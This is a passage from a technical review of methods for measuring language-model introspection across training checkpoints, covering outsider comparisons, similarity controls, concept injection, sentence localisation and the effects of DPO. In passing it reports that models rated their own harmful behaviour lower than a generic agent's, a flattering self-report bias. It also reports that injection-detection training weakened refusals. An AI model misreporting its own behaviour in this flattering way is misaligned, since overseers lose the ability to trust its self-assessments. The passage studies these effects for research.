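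Guo and colleagues found the opposite for hints, where Qwen3-8B explained itself about 10 points more accurately than a separately trained copy of the original model did. Differences in task and training may account for this. The advantage is more reliable for short answers, plausibly because predicting a property of one answer requires a model to simulate only that answer, whereas predicting the effect of an edit requires it to compare two answers. If a checkpoint study finds no self-specific advantage on one target, that result should therefore not be generalised to the others.

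### Similarity as a rival explanation

A model that predicts every model by working out what it would say itself will be most accurate about itself, less accurate about a close relative and least accurate about an unrelated model. Song, Mahowald and Hu object that the results of Binder and colleagues could reflect this pattern. Llama and GPT-4o differ in training data and in many other ways, so Llama may predict itself best only because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. Having each model predict the other does not rule this out, because each is most similar to itself.

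One test of introspection correlates model A's prompted preferences about grammar (ΔMeta) with model B's direct preferences (ΔDirect) for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. It then checks whether the correlation is higher when A and B are the same model than expected from their similarity alone.

They measure similarity in two ways. One sorts pairs into five classes, from most to least similar:

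- The same model
- Models that differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights
- The base and instruction-tuned versions of one model
- Other members of the same family
- Unrelated models

The other measure is the correlation between the two models' direct preferences, which does not depend on prompting at all.

With the classes alone, only unrelated models did significantly worse than a model paired with itself, and the difference was just 0.03. The main analysis then combined both measures in a regression:

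corr(ΔMeta of A, ΔDirect of B) = α + β × corr(ΔDirect of A, ΔDirect of B) + γ for the class of the pair

Same-model pairs are the reference class, with γ = 0. If models had privileged self-access, γ would be negative for the other classes, because their correlations would be lower than similarity predicts. Similarity did predict the correlations (β = 0.10), but γ was +0.05 for unrelated models and for members of the same family, and was not significantly different from zero for the two closest classes. The prompted answers therefore contained some information about the probabilities, but there was no sign of an extra benefit from being the same model.

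A second experiment tested word prediction instead of grammar by having models choose between two continuations of a text. It used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. Items in the last two sets have no correct answer, so models cannot agree just by both being right. Song, Mahowald and Hu again found no extra benefit, even when they analysed only the largest models.

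In the grammar experiment, the correlations between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so a self-specific effect would be hard to detect. Same-model pairs have a similarity of 1, so their expected value is a linear extrapolation from less similar pairs. If the true relation levels off at high similarity, that could produce the positive values of γ without any loss of self-access. Comparing a model with its seed variants avoids most of this problem, but only the OLMo 2 family had them.

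### Replies to the objection

The two studies also tested models under different conditions. Song, Mahowald and Hu used no fine-tuning, and Binder and colleagues also found self-prediction weak before fine-tuning. Binder and colleagues think their training draws out an ability that ordinary prompts do not. If they are right, a null result from prompting does not account for the gap between self-trained and cross-trained models. But Song, Mahowald and Hu point out that this gap was measured without controlling for similarity between models. The direct test would repeat the experiment with an outsider that differs from the target only in its random seed.

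The definition of introspection would matter a great deal in that test. A seed variant has seen the target's training data, so although it is no stronger than the target, it otherwise resembles the outsider in Binder and colleagues' definition more closely than GPT-4o does. If it predicted the target as well as the target predicts itself, the predicted facts would not count as introspective under that definition. Yet the target might still have made every prediction by simulating itself. In that case, the seed variant would have succeeded because it also simulated itself and got almost the same answers.

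Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, takes a position between the two sides. He thinks models predict themselves better than outsiders do because each model has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned. But he would call this self-modelling or self-simulation, and would reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states. A model's prediction that it would answer "Fuji" to a given prompt is about its behaviour, so it would count as self-modelling.

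For comparing checkpoints, this part of the dispute is mainly about naming. If the outsider stays comparable across checkpoints, a rise in the self-specific advantage means the same thing whether it is called introspection or self-modelling.

### The temperature study

In the temperature experiment by Song, Lederman and colleagues, models guessed their own temperature no better than other models did. The experiment also included a control. After a model had written a sentence and guessed its temperature in the same response, it read the prompt and finished sentence again, as an outsider would, and made a second guess. More accurate first guesses would have meant that writing the sentence gave the model extra information, while second guesses that beat those of other models would have meant that sharing the writer's weights helped. Neither advantage appeared, even though the test used only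 sentences from clearly low (0.5 or less) and clearly high (1.5 or more) temperatures.

This result is good evidence against treating a model's statement about its temperature as privileged. It is weaker evidence about self-prediction in general, because all the guesses were near chance, so the task couldn't show which predictor would be better. Temperature is also an unusual internal state because it acts after the forward pass, when the software picks a word from the model's probabilities. The model can therefore detect it only through the words already chosen. The model that wrote the text could in principle notice that it had given those words low probabilities, but nothing in ordinary training obviously rewards this.

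### Taking the self out of the question

An experimenter can also use the same model as the outsider by changing whom the question is about. Blandfort and Pawar did this for behavioural rates. The table gives the average correlation between predicted rates and a model's measured rates for each source of predictions.

| Source of the predictions | Shown the exact test questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
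| The model, asked about itself | Yes | +0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | Yes | +0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves (averaged) | Yes | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour (averaged) | Not applicable | +0.53 |

Naming the model as the subject of the question did not help. The self-question scored 0.03 lower than the generic question (95% confidence interval: 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher), so any advantage it has is probably small. The other models' averaged answers did better than the target's own, but averaging reduces random error, so this does not show that any single outside model predicted the target better than the target predicted itself.

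In one development test, six models predicted their own and each other's accuracy by academic subject without seeing the exact questions. Each of the other five models predicted Llama-3.3-70B's results better than Llama did. Their forecasts correlated with its results at 0.29 to 0.50, compared with only 0.07 for Llama's own forecast. On average across all six, the models predicted themselves about as well as they predicted each other (correlations of 0.16 and 0.15).

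The generic question is an imperfect control because a model asked about AI agents in general might simulate its own response and report that. Both questions would then draw on the same self-access. Blandfort and Pawar partly address this by rewriting the instructions in the third person, and the difference between the self-question and the generic question was still only 0.01. But the models still saw the test items, so they could have worked out their own responses to them.

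Scoring each model's answers against every model's behaviour avoids this weakness. If a model drew on knowledge of itself, its answers should match its own behaviour best, however the question was worded. The answers about itself correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with that of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02. The 0.27 differs slightly from the 0.24 above because this analysis skips constant answers. The generic answers showed a similarly small advantage.

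### What self-reports add to the outside view

Even a model that loses to the cross-model average could know something the average lacks. The partial correlation measures this. For a model's self-prediction p, its measured behaviour y and the average behaviour m of the other models, it is

r(p,y | m) = [r(p,y) − r(p,m) r(y,m)] / √{[1 − r(p,m)²][1 − r(y,m)²]}.

Suppose that a self-prediction correlates at 0.35 with the model's behaviour and at 0.50 with the average, and that the average correlates at 0.60 with the model's behaviour. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.35 − (0.50 × 0.60) = 0.05, and the partial correlation is about 0.07, so nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge is knowledge of how models in general behave.

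In Blandfort and Pawar's data, self-reports based only on a description added nothing detectable beyond the average (+0.04, interval −0.06 to +0.14). Predictions based on the exact questions added a little (partial correlation +0.12, interval +0.05 to +0.20). The correlation was positive in 52 of 87 model-evaluation combinations, and most of the gain came from DiscrimEval and Sycophancy.

This remainder is the study's best evidence for self-knowledge, but it could also reflect knowledge that isn't specific to the model itself. A model's prediction might reflect that an exam question is misleading in a way that affects many models outside the comparison group. This would raise the partial correlation, even though any careful reader could have spotted the problem. Repeating the calculation with the answers about AI agents in general would help distinguish the two, since self-knowledge should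 make the remainder larger for the question about the model itself.

Blandfort and Pawar ran a more direct test of this kind. They subtracted a model's answer about a generic agent from its answer about itself, then correlated the result with the model's measured rate minus the average rate of the other models. If a model gave way more than most in an area such as law and could predict this, its self-prediction would be higher there. With the exact questions, the correlations were −0.03 and +0.05 for two versions of the wording, and neither differed significantly from zero.

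The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that they gave lower estimates for harmful behaviours. Their estimates were 0.09 lower for themselves than for a generic agent when they were given the exact questions, and 0.15 lower when they were given only a description. This flattering shift could make the self-question score worse than the generic one if predictions are scored by average error. Reporting the error's direction alongside the correlation separates this bias from how well the predictions track behaviour.

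These controls are strong evidence that the tested models, when prompted, do not have substantial private knowledge of their behavioural rates. The Capability results add little to this evidence because their self-specific share is close to zero. The controls do not contradict the fine-tuned models' advantage on short answers, because that experiment had a different target and used training to bring out the ability.

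### An outsider trained once and then frozen

The checkpoint changes over a training run, and the outsider may change too. Either change can affect the self-specific advantage. None of the studies above deals directly with choosing an outsider for a series of checkpoints, but their results show problems with the main options.

Training one outsider on the behaviour of checkpoint 0 and using it for the whole run takes the least compute, but its predictions become outdated. In an invented example, the target predicts itself with 65% accuracy at both an early and a late checkpoint, while the frozen outsider starts at 60%. By the late checkpoint, behaviour has changed on 30% of items, and the outsider is right on 20% of those and 60% of the rest. Its accuracy falls to 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%, so the measured self-specific advantage grows from 5 points to 17. An outsider with up-to-date training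 might still have scored 60%, which would have kept the advantage at 5 points.

An outsider can keep the same weights while receiving new information about each model. Blandfort and Pawar did this by having Claude Sonnet 4 read each model's behavioural records. In a checkpoint series, the experimenter would replace these records at every checkpoint but keep the number of examples and the conditions the same. The checkpoint must see the same records as the outsider, or the outsider has an unfair advantage.

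The analyst may also be better or worse than the checkpoint at reading records, and the checkpoint's own reading skill can improve during training. To separate this skill from self-access, the experimenter can repeat Blandfort and Pawar's comparison, in which each model read its own record and those of the other models. If a model's advantage on its own record grew across checkpoints, that would suggest that training had given it some special way of using that record.

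A frozen analyst (an outside model kept unchanged across checkpoints) should be an open-weight model whose weights the experimenter has saved. A commercial model might have to be replaced during the run, and scores from before and after the replacement would not be directly comparable.

### An outsider retrained at every checkpoint

At each checkpoint, the experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same outside model on that checkpoint's behaviour, using the same prompts and number of examples as for the copy trained to predict itself. Further fine-tuning the previous checkpoint's outside model would save compute, but its predictions could still partly reflect the earlier checkpoint's behaviour.

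Fine-tuning adds noise, because two runs with the same data can end with different accuracies, for example when the examples arrive in a different order. Binder and colleagues dismissed a one-point gain in a separate test of hidden messages because of this variation, even though the gain might have been statistically significant.

Suppose each fine-tuned model's score varies by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The advantage at one checkpoint is the difference between two models' scores. A change in the advantage between checkpoints involves four scores, so its standard deviation is √4 × 1.5 = 3 points, and a gain of 4 points could easily be chance. Averaging three runs of each model reduces the standard deviation to about 1.7 points.

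The compute needed for fine-tuning limits how often this comparison is practical. Testing both directions, as Binder and colleagues did, takes three fine-tuned models per checkpoint: the checkpoint predicting itself, the outsider predicting the checkpoint, and the checkpoint predicting the outsider. It also takes one model of the outsider predicting itself, which can be reused for every checkpoint. Ten checkpoints with three runs each would need 3 × (3 × 10 + 1) = 93 fine-tuned models. Testing only the first, middle and last checkpoints would need 30.

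Equal data also does not guarantee a fair comparison if the outsider would still improve with more examples. Plotting the outsider's accuracy against the number of examples at the first and last checkpoints would show whether it has levelled off at both. If it has levelled off only at the first, a later rise in the self-specific advantage may just mean that the outsider needed more examples to learn a more complicated behaviour.

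### A sibling or an earlier checkpoint

Answering the similarity objection requires an outsider as close to the target as possible, and a training run produces many candidates. An earlier checkpoint is the easiest to obtain. If its self-predictions already exist, scoring them against the current checkpoint's behaviour gives A(0,t) without running any model again.

Using a sibling as the outside predictor can hide self-knowledge, because the sibling shares most of it. In another invented example, two neighbouring checkpoints behave identically on 95% of items, and each predicts its own answers with 70% accuracy by simulating itself. The older checkpoint will also predict the newer one's answers correctly on 70% of those items. If it is right on 20% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 67.5%. The newer checkpoint leads by only 2.5 points, even though all its correct predictions came from self-simulation.

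A small or absent lead over a sibling is therefore weak evidence against self-access, but a large lead is unusually strong evidence for it. The 10-point lead in Guo and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence because the outside explainer began as a copy of the same original model.

Items on which the siblings behave differently are the most informative. If each sibling's predictions fit its own behaviour better than the other's on these items, neither general knowledge of models nor greater skill can easily explain the result. If the siblings disagree on 5% of items, a set of 1,000 contains only 50 such items, so the experimenter may need to search a much larger set.

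An earlier checkpoint is also less trained and may be worse at the prediction task. The two-way calculation from Binder's experiment deals with this:

b = ½ [A(t,t) + A(0,0) − A(0,t) − A(t,0)]

It cancels differences in skill and predictability to the extent that their effects are additive. A stale self-description raises A(t,0) and so lowers b. Restarting training from a checkpoint with the data in a different order gives a fairer sibling, because the two models are equally trained. This takes a lot of compute for a long pretraining run, but for a short fine-tuning stage it may take less than the predictions themselves.

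### A fixed pool of other models

Researchers need to measure the behaviour of a pool of other models only once if the test items stay fixed, and averaging over many models reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. The average gives a good estimate of what the checkpoint has in common with other models. It doesn't measure what an outsider could learn by studying this particular checkpoint, so outperforming the pool is weaker evidence of privileged access than outperforming a trained outsider.

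The pool can also predict the checkpoint better at some stages of training than at others. Finished chat models predict a base model's behaviour poorly, and their average will probably be more accurate once post-training has turned the checkpoint into an assistant. The self-specific advantage could then shrink even if the checkpoint's own predictions had not become worse. Scoring a second pool, made up of base models, alongside the first at every checkpoint would help to reveal this.

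A fair comparison sets the checkpoint's score against both a typical member of the pool and the pool's average prediction, because averaging reduces random error. The model's general knowledge of how assistants behave may also improve during training, which is a reason to ask each checkpoint about AI agents in general.

### Tracking how close the outsider is

Any outsider's similarity to the checkpoint may change during the training run. If the two become less similar, the outsider may predict less well, and the self-specific advantage may grow for that reason alone. Experimenters can track similarity simply by recording the share of object-level questions on which the two give the same answer.

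Researchers can also compare activations if the models are open. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) measures how similar several explainer models are to their target, Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. One is the dot product of the two models' activations at the same layer and token. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recurring features, to compare where the target's features are active in the two models. Either measure could show that an outsider has become less like the checkpoint before their answers clearly differ.

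An experimenter with several outsiders at different distances from the model can repeat the test of Song, Mahowald and Hu at each checkpoint. They plot each outsider's accuracy against its similarity to the checkpoint and see whether the checkpoint's accuracy at predicting itself lies above the trend. If it rises further above the trend as training continues, greater distance from the outsiders is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test needs at least one close sibling among the outsiders, because a trend drawn only from distant models is weak evidence of how accurate a near-identical outsider would be.

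If a study can include only one kind of trained outsider, retraining it at a few checkpoints is safer than using a frozen one at every checkpoint. Retraining adds noise, but researchers can measure that noise by repeating the training. Repeating runs with a frozen outsider doesn't help them measure how out of date it is.

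## Using activation interventions as ground truth

The experimenter knows what an activation intervention changed, so there is no need to re-elicit a behaviour to establish the ground truth, and general knowledge of chatbots does not help an outsider guess it. Using interventions to compare checkpoints is difficult because the same intervention can have almost no effect on one checkpoint and leave another unable to write a sentence.

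### Concept injection

In Lindsey's experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenter adds a vector that stands for a concept such as "bread". The vector is a list of numbers, one for each number in the residual stream. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its residual stream at one layer (another word for block) just before it replies. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The difference is the concept vector.
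2. Explain to the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its mind, then ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On injection trials, multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it at the same layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Have a second language model judge the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, claim to notice an injected thought, and name the right concept, and the claim must not come after the concept.

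The order matters because a model that has already written "amphitheaters" for no reason can infer from its own text that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. It never claimed to notice a thought on control trials, but the base models that Lindsey tested often did. None of those base models named the right concept on injection trials more often than it falsely claimed to notice a thought on control trials.

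The result depends heavily on injection strength. If the injection is too weak, the model doesn't detect it. If it is too strong, the model writes garbled text or talks about the concept without recognizing that it was injected. A vector can also affect the reply even when the model doesn't detect it. For example, in one reply with "ocean" injected, the model denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

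### Why a yes/no question needs control trials

A model that always says "yes" appears to detect every injection. Trials with no injection expose this, because the model says "yes" on those too. They also catch false alarms caused by the prompt. For example, Macar and colleagues report in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that numbering a trial 30 made Google's Gemma 3 27B claim to detect "apples".

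However, trials with no injection cannot show whether the injection itself pushes the model towards "yes". Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, looked for such a push in Llama-3.1-8B. They injected concept vectors into a sentence, asked the model whether it detected an injected thought there, and compared the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, the logit for "NO" was 3.96 higher. They corrected for this difference and counted any remaining preference for "YES" as a detection. With the strongest injection at the first layer, accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% by chance.

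They then made the same injections but asked questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The strongest injection moved the model towards "YES" by 3.22 on these questions and by 3.19 on the question about injected thoughts. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the apparent detection was a general push towards "YES". Even the strongest injection didn't change the typical answer to the question about injected thoughts, because it only reduced the lead of "NO" from 3.96 to 0.77.

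Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The push toward "yes" therefore seems to depend on the model and the intervention. Training could create or remove it, so each checkpoint needs both controls, asking the real question without an injection and asking unrelated questions with one.

### Sentence localisation

Hahami and colleagues also designed a test that a push towards "yes" cannot affect:

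1. Draw ten short sentences and number them.
2. Add a concept vector to the tokens of the first sentence only.
3. Ask which sentence has the injected thought, and take the number with the highest logit as the answer.
4. Repeat with the same ten sentences, moving the injection to the second sentence, then the third, and so on.

With an injection at layer 2, Llama-3.1-8B found the right sentence in up to 88% of trials, where chance is 10%. Accuracy fell to chance beyond layer 8.

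Every trial contains an injection, so the test has no false-positive rate to estimate. The text stays the same while the injection's position changes, so the model cannot infer the answer from the wording. A model that always answers "1" is right in exactly one trial out of ten. In a related test, the experimenters injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the sentence with the stronger injection in up to 83% of trials, where chance was 50%.

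A perturbed sentence might attract the model's answer whatever the question, so localisation also needs a control for this bias. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed one of two sentences and asked the model an unrelated question, such as which sentence was about animals. If the perturbation had attracted the answer, accuracy would have fallen towards 50%, but it stayed above 95% for every model over the range of strengths they later used.

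Adding "none" to the options makes the results depend again on how readily a model reports anything at all. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten token positions or at none. They found two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a position at all, and "router" heads help it select which one. Intervening on the gate heads could suppress the report even when the router heads supplied the location. A checkpoint could therefore start answering "none" more often without losing the information about where the concept was injected.

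### Scaling the injection

The coefficient of 5 that gave Llama its 88% means little for another model, because the residual stream may hold much larger or smaller numbers there. Rubin and colleagues therefore scale the injection to each checkpoint. For every token t in the chosen sentence, they change the residual stream h at layer L to

h_t + α · r_L · v̂.

Here v̂ is a unit vector that sets the direction of the change, α is the strength, and r_L is the median norm of the residual stream at that layer over the tokens of nine ordinary sentences. With α = 4, for example, the injection is four times as long as a typical token's residual stream vector.

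The measured median norm at the relevant layer of Llama-3.1-8B was about 2.46, so a coefficient of 5 corresponds to an α of about 2. If the norm at a later checkpoint were twice as large, the same coefficient would give an α of about 1. An experimenter who kept the coefficient fixed could mistake the effect of the weaker injection for a loss of introspective ability.

### The reporting gap in pretraining

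Rubin and colleagues used this formula in a nine-sentence localisation test on the pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. On the same trials, they trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the model's activations just before it answered. The reporting gap is the probe's accuracy minus the model's. All injections in the table use α = 4, and chance is 11.1%.

| Checkpoint | Injection layer | Probe | Model's answer | Reporting gap |
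|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% | 87.2 points |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% | 9.5 points |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% | 45.4 points |

The model thus learned to report the altered sentence's location well after a probe could decode it. The architecture provides some location information even without training. At step 0, with random weights, the probe reached 37.2% accuracy, compared with 11.3% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. In separately initialised random networks, a probe still found the altered sentence in 21.5% of trials after 256 tokens of unrelated text, with an injection eight times the typical norm.

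The early model's 11.1% score is weak evidence about whether it had access to the location, because a model that could not yet follow the question would score the same. Asking it an ordinary question in the same format, such as which sentence mentions a dog, would help check whether it could follow such questions.

Fornasiere and colleagues did something similar for OLMo 3.1 32B, but with perturbations that carry no meaning. They used dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, and Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to each activation. The pretraining checkpoints could answer simple comprehension questions about two sentences well before they could identify which of the two had been perturbed, so learning to answer A-or-B questions does not fully explain the late rise in localisation accuracy. The released base model's accuracy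 was above chance, and every post-trained checkpoint exceeded 95%.

The reporting gap helps to interpret a low score. If the probe is also at chance, the injection may have left no readable trace where the model answers. If the probe is near 100%, the problem more likely lies in using or reporting the information. The gap does not measure how much information the model has but does not report, because the probe learns from 288 labelled trials while the model gets no examples. Successful decoding also does not show that the model uses the features the probe relies on, as Rubin and colleagues point out.

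### Detection after preference optimisation

OLMo's results are different on the yes/no task. Macar and colleagues' main score for the training stages of OLMo 3.1 32B is the true positive rate (how often the model claims a detection when there was an injection) minus the false positive rate (how often it does so when there was none). The score was −11.5 points after supervised fine-tuning, meaning the model claimed detections more often without an injection than with one, and +9.8 points after direct preference optimisation (DPO).

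To find out which part of DPO mattered, Macar and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the supervised checkpoint on 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They swapped the two answers in a random half of the pairs for the shuffled version, and in every pair for the reversed version.

| Checkpoint | True minus false positives | Detected and named the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Official supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
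| Official DPO | +9.8 points | 3.5% |
| Copy with standard DPO | +14.4 points | 7.0% |
| Copy with shuffled DPO | +0.6 points | 3.6% |
| Copy with reversed DPO | −21.8 points | 1.0% |
| Copy with SFT on preferred answers | −13.5 points | 4.6% |

Shuffling keeps the text and the training method but removes any consistent preference, and the gain almost disappears. Training on the preferred answers alone does not produce it. The gain seems to require the contrast between better and worse answers, though no particular subject matter was necessary. But DPO does not guarantee the gain, and the score was −0.3 with a setting that holds the model closer to its starting point.

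### Two metrics that disagree

The last column of the table ranks some checkpoints differently. The copy trained with SFT on preferred answers scores 4.6%, compared with 1.7% for the official SFT checkpoint, but it is worse at distinguishing injections from blank trials (−13.5 against −11.5). The shuffled copy scores 3.6%, slightly above the official DPO checkpoint's 3.5%, although it barely distinguishes the two kinds of trial.

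The definition of the metric explains this. It is the share of injection trials on which the model both claims a detection and names the right concept:

P(detect and identify | injection).

The score leaves out blank trials, so it can rise just because a checkpoint claims detections more often. Suppose that one checkpoint claims a detection on 40% of all trials and another on 80%, with or without an injection. If each names the right concept in 5% of its claims on injection trials, they score 2% and 4%, even though neither can detect an injection. A checkpoint can also name the concept without noticing anything unusual, because the injection makes related words more probable.

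Anyone reusing these results will need the definition in the paper's methods section, because the formula in the results table's caption is wrong. The caption gives the probability of "detected" and "injected" given an injection, which is the true positive rate. Under that formula, the official DPO checkpoint would have a true positive rate of 3.5% and an impossible false positive rate of −6.3%.

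### Better detection or a higher threshold

DPO might have improved detection, or only made the model more reluctant to say "yes". Fornasiere and colleagues found evidence of such reluctance when they asked OLMo's checkpoints whether a single sentence had been perturbed. After supervised fine-tuning, the model said "yes" more often as the perturbation grew stronger. DPO reduced "yes" answers to this question, but it reduced them even more for questions with no right answer, such as whether an earlier coin toss had landed on heads. It did not change answers to questions whose correct answer was "yes". They conclude that DPO raised the model's threshold for saying "yes" without lowering its sensitivity.

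A higher threshold can turn a negative score into a positive one if injections have mixed effects. In a made-up example, the model says "yes" whenever its internal evidence exceeds a threshold. On blank trials, the evidence follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On injection trials, the mean is also 0, but the standard deviation is 2 because some concepts push the model towards "yes" and others towards "no".

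| Threshold | "Yes" on injection trials | "Yes" on blank trials | True minus false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 60% | 69% | −9 points |
| 1.5 | 23% | 7% | +16 points |

The evidence is the same in both rows. Concepts differ this much in practice. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others.

They also found evidence that post-training changes more than the threshold. They identified internal features in Gemma's instruction-tuned version that promote the answer "no" and become less active when an injection is strong, whatever its direction. The most important of these features responded much more weakly in the base model. This suggests that post-training creates or strengthens a detection mechanism, but the comparison is only between the base and finished models, so it does not show what DPO contributed.

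To separate the two explanations, an experimenter can record the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" on every trial. They can then calculate how often a random injection trial has a higher value than a random blank trial. In the invented example, this figure is 50% at both thresholds. If it rose between OLMo's supervised and DPO checkpoints, a change of threshold could not fully explain the rise. Repeating the calculation with unrelated questions would show how much of the rise came from a general push towards "yes".

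### Keeping the injection comparable

The direction that represents a concept such as "bread" can change during training, so the experimenter should compute a new concept vector at every checkpoint, as both Rubin and colleagues and Macar and colleagues did. But a very early checkpoint may not represent the concept at all, and its "bread" vector may then be little more than an arbitrary direction. Random directions provide a comparison that does not depend on what the model has learned. In the released OLMo 3 base model, with injections at layer 6, the model answered correctly on 42.8% of trials with concept vectors and 32.6% of trials with random ones. Pooling the two kinds of trial would hide a change that affected only one of them.

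The experimenter must also decide when two injections count as equally strong. Macar and colleagues multiply each checkpoint's raw concept vector by the same number, so a checkpoint with a longer vector gets a longer injection. Scaling by the median norm removes that difference, but the same relative length can still disrupt one checkpoint more than another.

The alternative is to match injections by their effect on the model's output. Fornasiere and colleagues set an upper limit on perturbation strength for each model by raising it until accuracy on easy comprehension questions fell below 95%. An experimenter could instead choose α so that the injection changes next-word probabilities on neutral text by the same amount at every checkpoint. But if training makes a model more sensitive to perturbations, and therefore better at reporting them, matching by effect will weaken the injection and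 may remove the measured improvement.

Fornasiere and colleagues set their lower limit on perturbation strength by localisation accuracy, which is the ability under study, so that limit would be a poor basis for matching checkpoints. For dropout, the limit was 0.06 after supervised fine-tuning but 0.26 after DPO, so the DPO checkpoint needed a stronger perturbation before it could locate anything. For Gaussian noise, it was 0.02 at both checkpoints. Each checkpoint's detection curve covers its own range, so the weakest dropout tested was stronger for the DPO checkpoint. The claim that DPO left sensitivity unchanged is therefore easier to defend for noise than for dropout.

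Matching injections by norm is the simpler main analysis for a series of checkpoints. Repeating the test at the first, middle and last checkpoints with injections matched by effect would show whether the trend depends on the matching method.

The intervention's layer and strength can stay fixed throughout the run or vary with the checkpoint. A fixed setting keeps the task the same, but it favours whichever checkpoint the experimenter used to choose it. Rubin and colleagues selected layer 0 and α = 4 because the released base model answered best there. Earlier checkpoints might have done better at another layer, so the fixed setting could exaggerate the improvement over training.

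Choosing the best setting separately for each checkpoint estimates what each one can do under favourable conditions, but the highest of many scores is partly due to luck. To avoid this, Rubin and colleagues also chose settings on two sets of trials and scored them on a third. The search must cover the same layers and strengths at every checkpoint, because a wider search has more chances to find a high score.

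A study can report both the score at the fixed setting and the best score. If localisation improves at the fixed setting but the best score stays level, the most effective layer has probably moved. The study should also report the probe's accuracy beside each score and train a new probe at every checkpoint, because a frozen probe may fail only because the format of the activations has changed. When Rubin and colleagues removed the sentence numbers in a test on random networks, the accuracy of frozen probes fell from 20.6–28.9% to about chance.

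### What else could explain the reports

A model that correctly reports an injection may have noticed only that something is unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out that a standard concept-injection test cannot distinguish this from detecting the injection itself, because every unusual trial is also an injection trial. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to that concept.

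Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B showed the usual pattern of few false alarms on normal trials and some correct detections. When they could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they also often reported an injection on the obsession trials, which manipulated them through the prompt instead. When they were given a separate answer for prompt manipulation, Llama mostly chose "injection" regardless of the trial type, Qwen mostly chose "nothing", and neither could reliably distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

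This is strong evidence against taking "I detect an injected thought" literally. It does not show that the models lack all access to their internal states, since the obsession prompt also changes their activations, and a model could detect an unusual state without identifying its cause. Singh and colleagues accept this, but they count a report as introspective only if the model represents a fact about its own state and does not merely react to that state. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation norm exceeds a threshold would detect injections reliably without meeting that requirement.

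Obsession trials are easy to add to a checkpoint study. If a later checkpoint reports more injections on both obsession and injection trials, it may have become better at noticing odd situations in general. An increase on injection trials alone would be better evidence that it is sensitive to its activations.

Another approach computes a quantity from the unmodified activations and uses it as the right answer. The model sees examples labelled by that quantity and must predict the label of a new one. This test is weaker because the label may also be predictable from the text. In one such task, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input alone, and it matched or beat the model's own predictions. In another, they removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

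Ferrara's 2026 paper *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* applied a similar control to interventions by comparing the model's reports with those of a text-only observer, which reads the same text but has no access to the activations. It found no advantage for the model. Rubin and colleagues note, however, that linear probes could recover information about the interventions even where the model's verbal reports were unreliable. Such a null result applies only to the settings tested. For example, if tested at layer 6 alone, OLMo's base model would have seemed much worse at localisation than it is.

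### Training a model to report injections

Training can make models much better at reporting injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) improved small models' sentence localisation with targeted training. Macar and colleagues describe another study, in which Rivera and Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to name 71.2% of concepts that were not in the training data, without false alarms. The training also weakened the models' refusals.

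Macar and colleagues made a much smaller change. They used 400 concepts to train a single vector that is always added to Gemma 3 27B's activations, then tested it on 100 other concepts. The detection rate rose by about 75 percentage points, and the share of trials on which the model also named the concept rose by about 55 points, still with no false positives. Injections remained easiest to detect at broadly the same layers. The researchers take this as a sign that the vector amplified a mechanism the model already had. Reducing Gemma's tendency to refuse also raised detection, from 10.8% to 63.8%, although false positives rose to 7.3%.

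A checkpoint study can usefully score each checkpoint a second time with a small trained vector. Suppose an earlier checkpoint detects 10% of injections when simply asked and a later one detects 40%, but both reach 80% after the experimenter trains a vector for each. They probably differ mainly in how readily they report what they detect. If they instead reach 30% and 80%, the later checkpoint has some ability that brief training could not bring out in the earlier one. As with fine-tuned copies, the training must be the same at both checkpoints.

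### From injected facts to ordinary behaviour

Even if a model reliably detected injections, that would be little evidence about whether it can predict its own answers. In the main OLMo comparison, the injected vector was four times as long as a typical token's residual stream vector. Nothing like that is added to a model's activations when it keeps or changes its answer after an objection.

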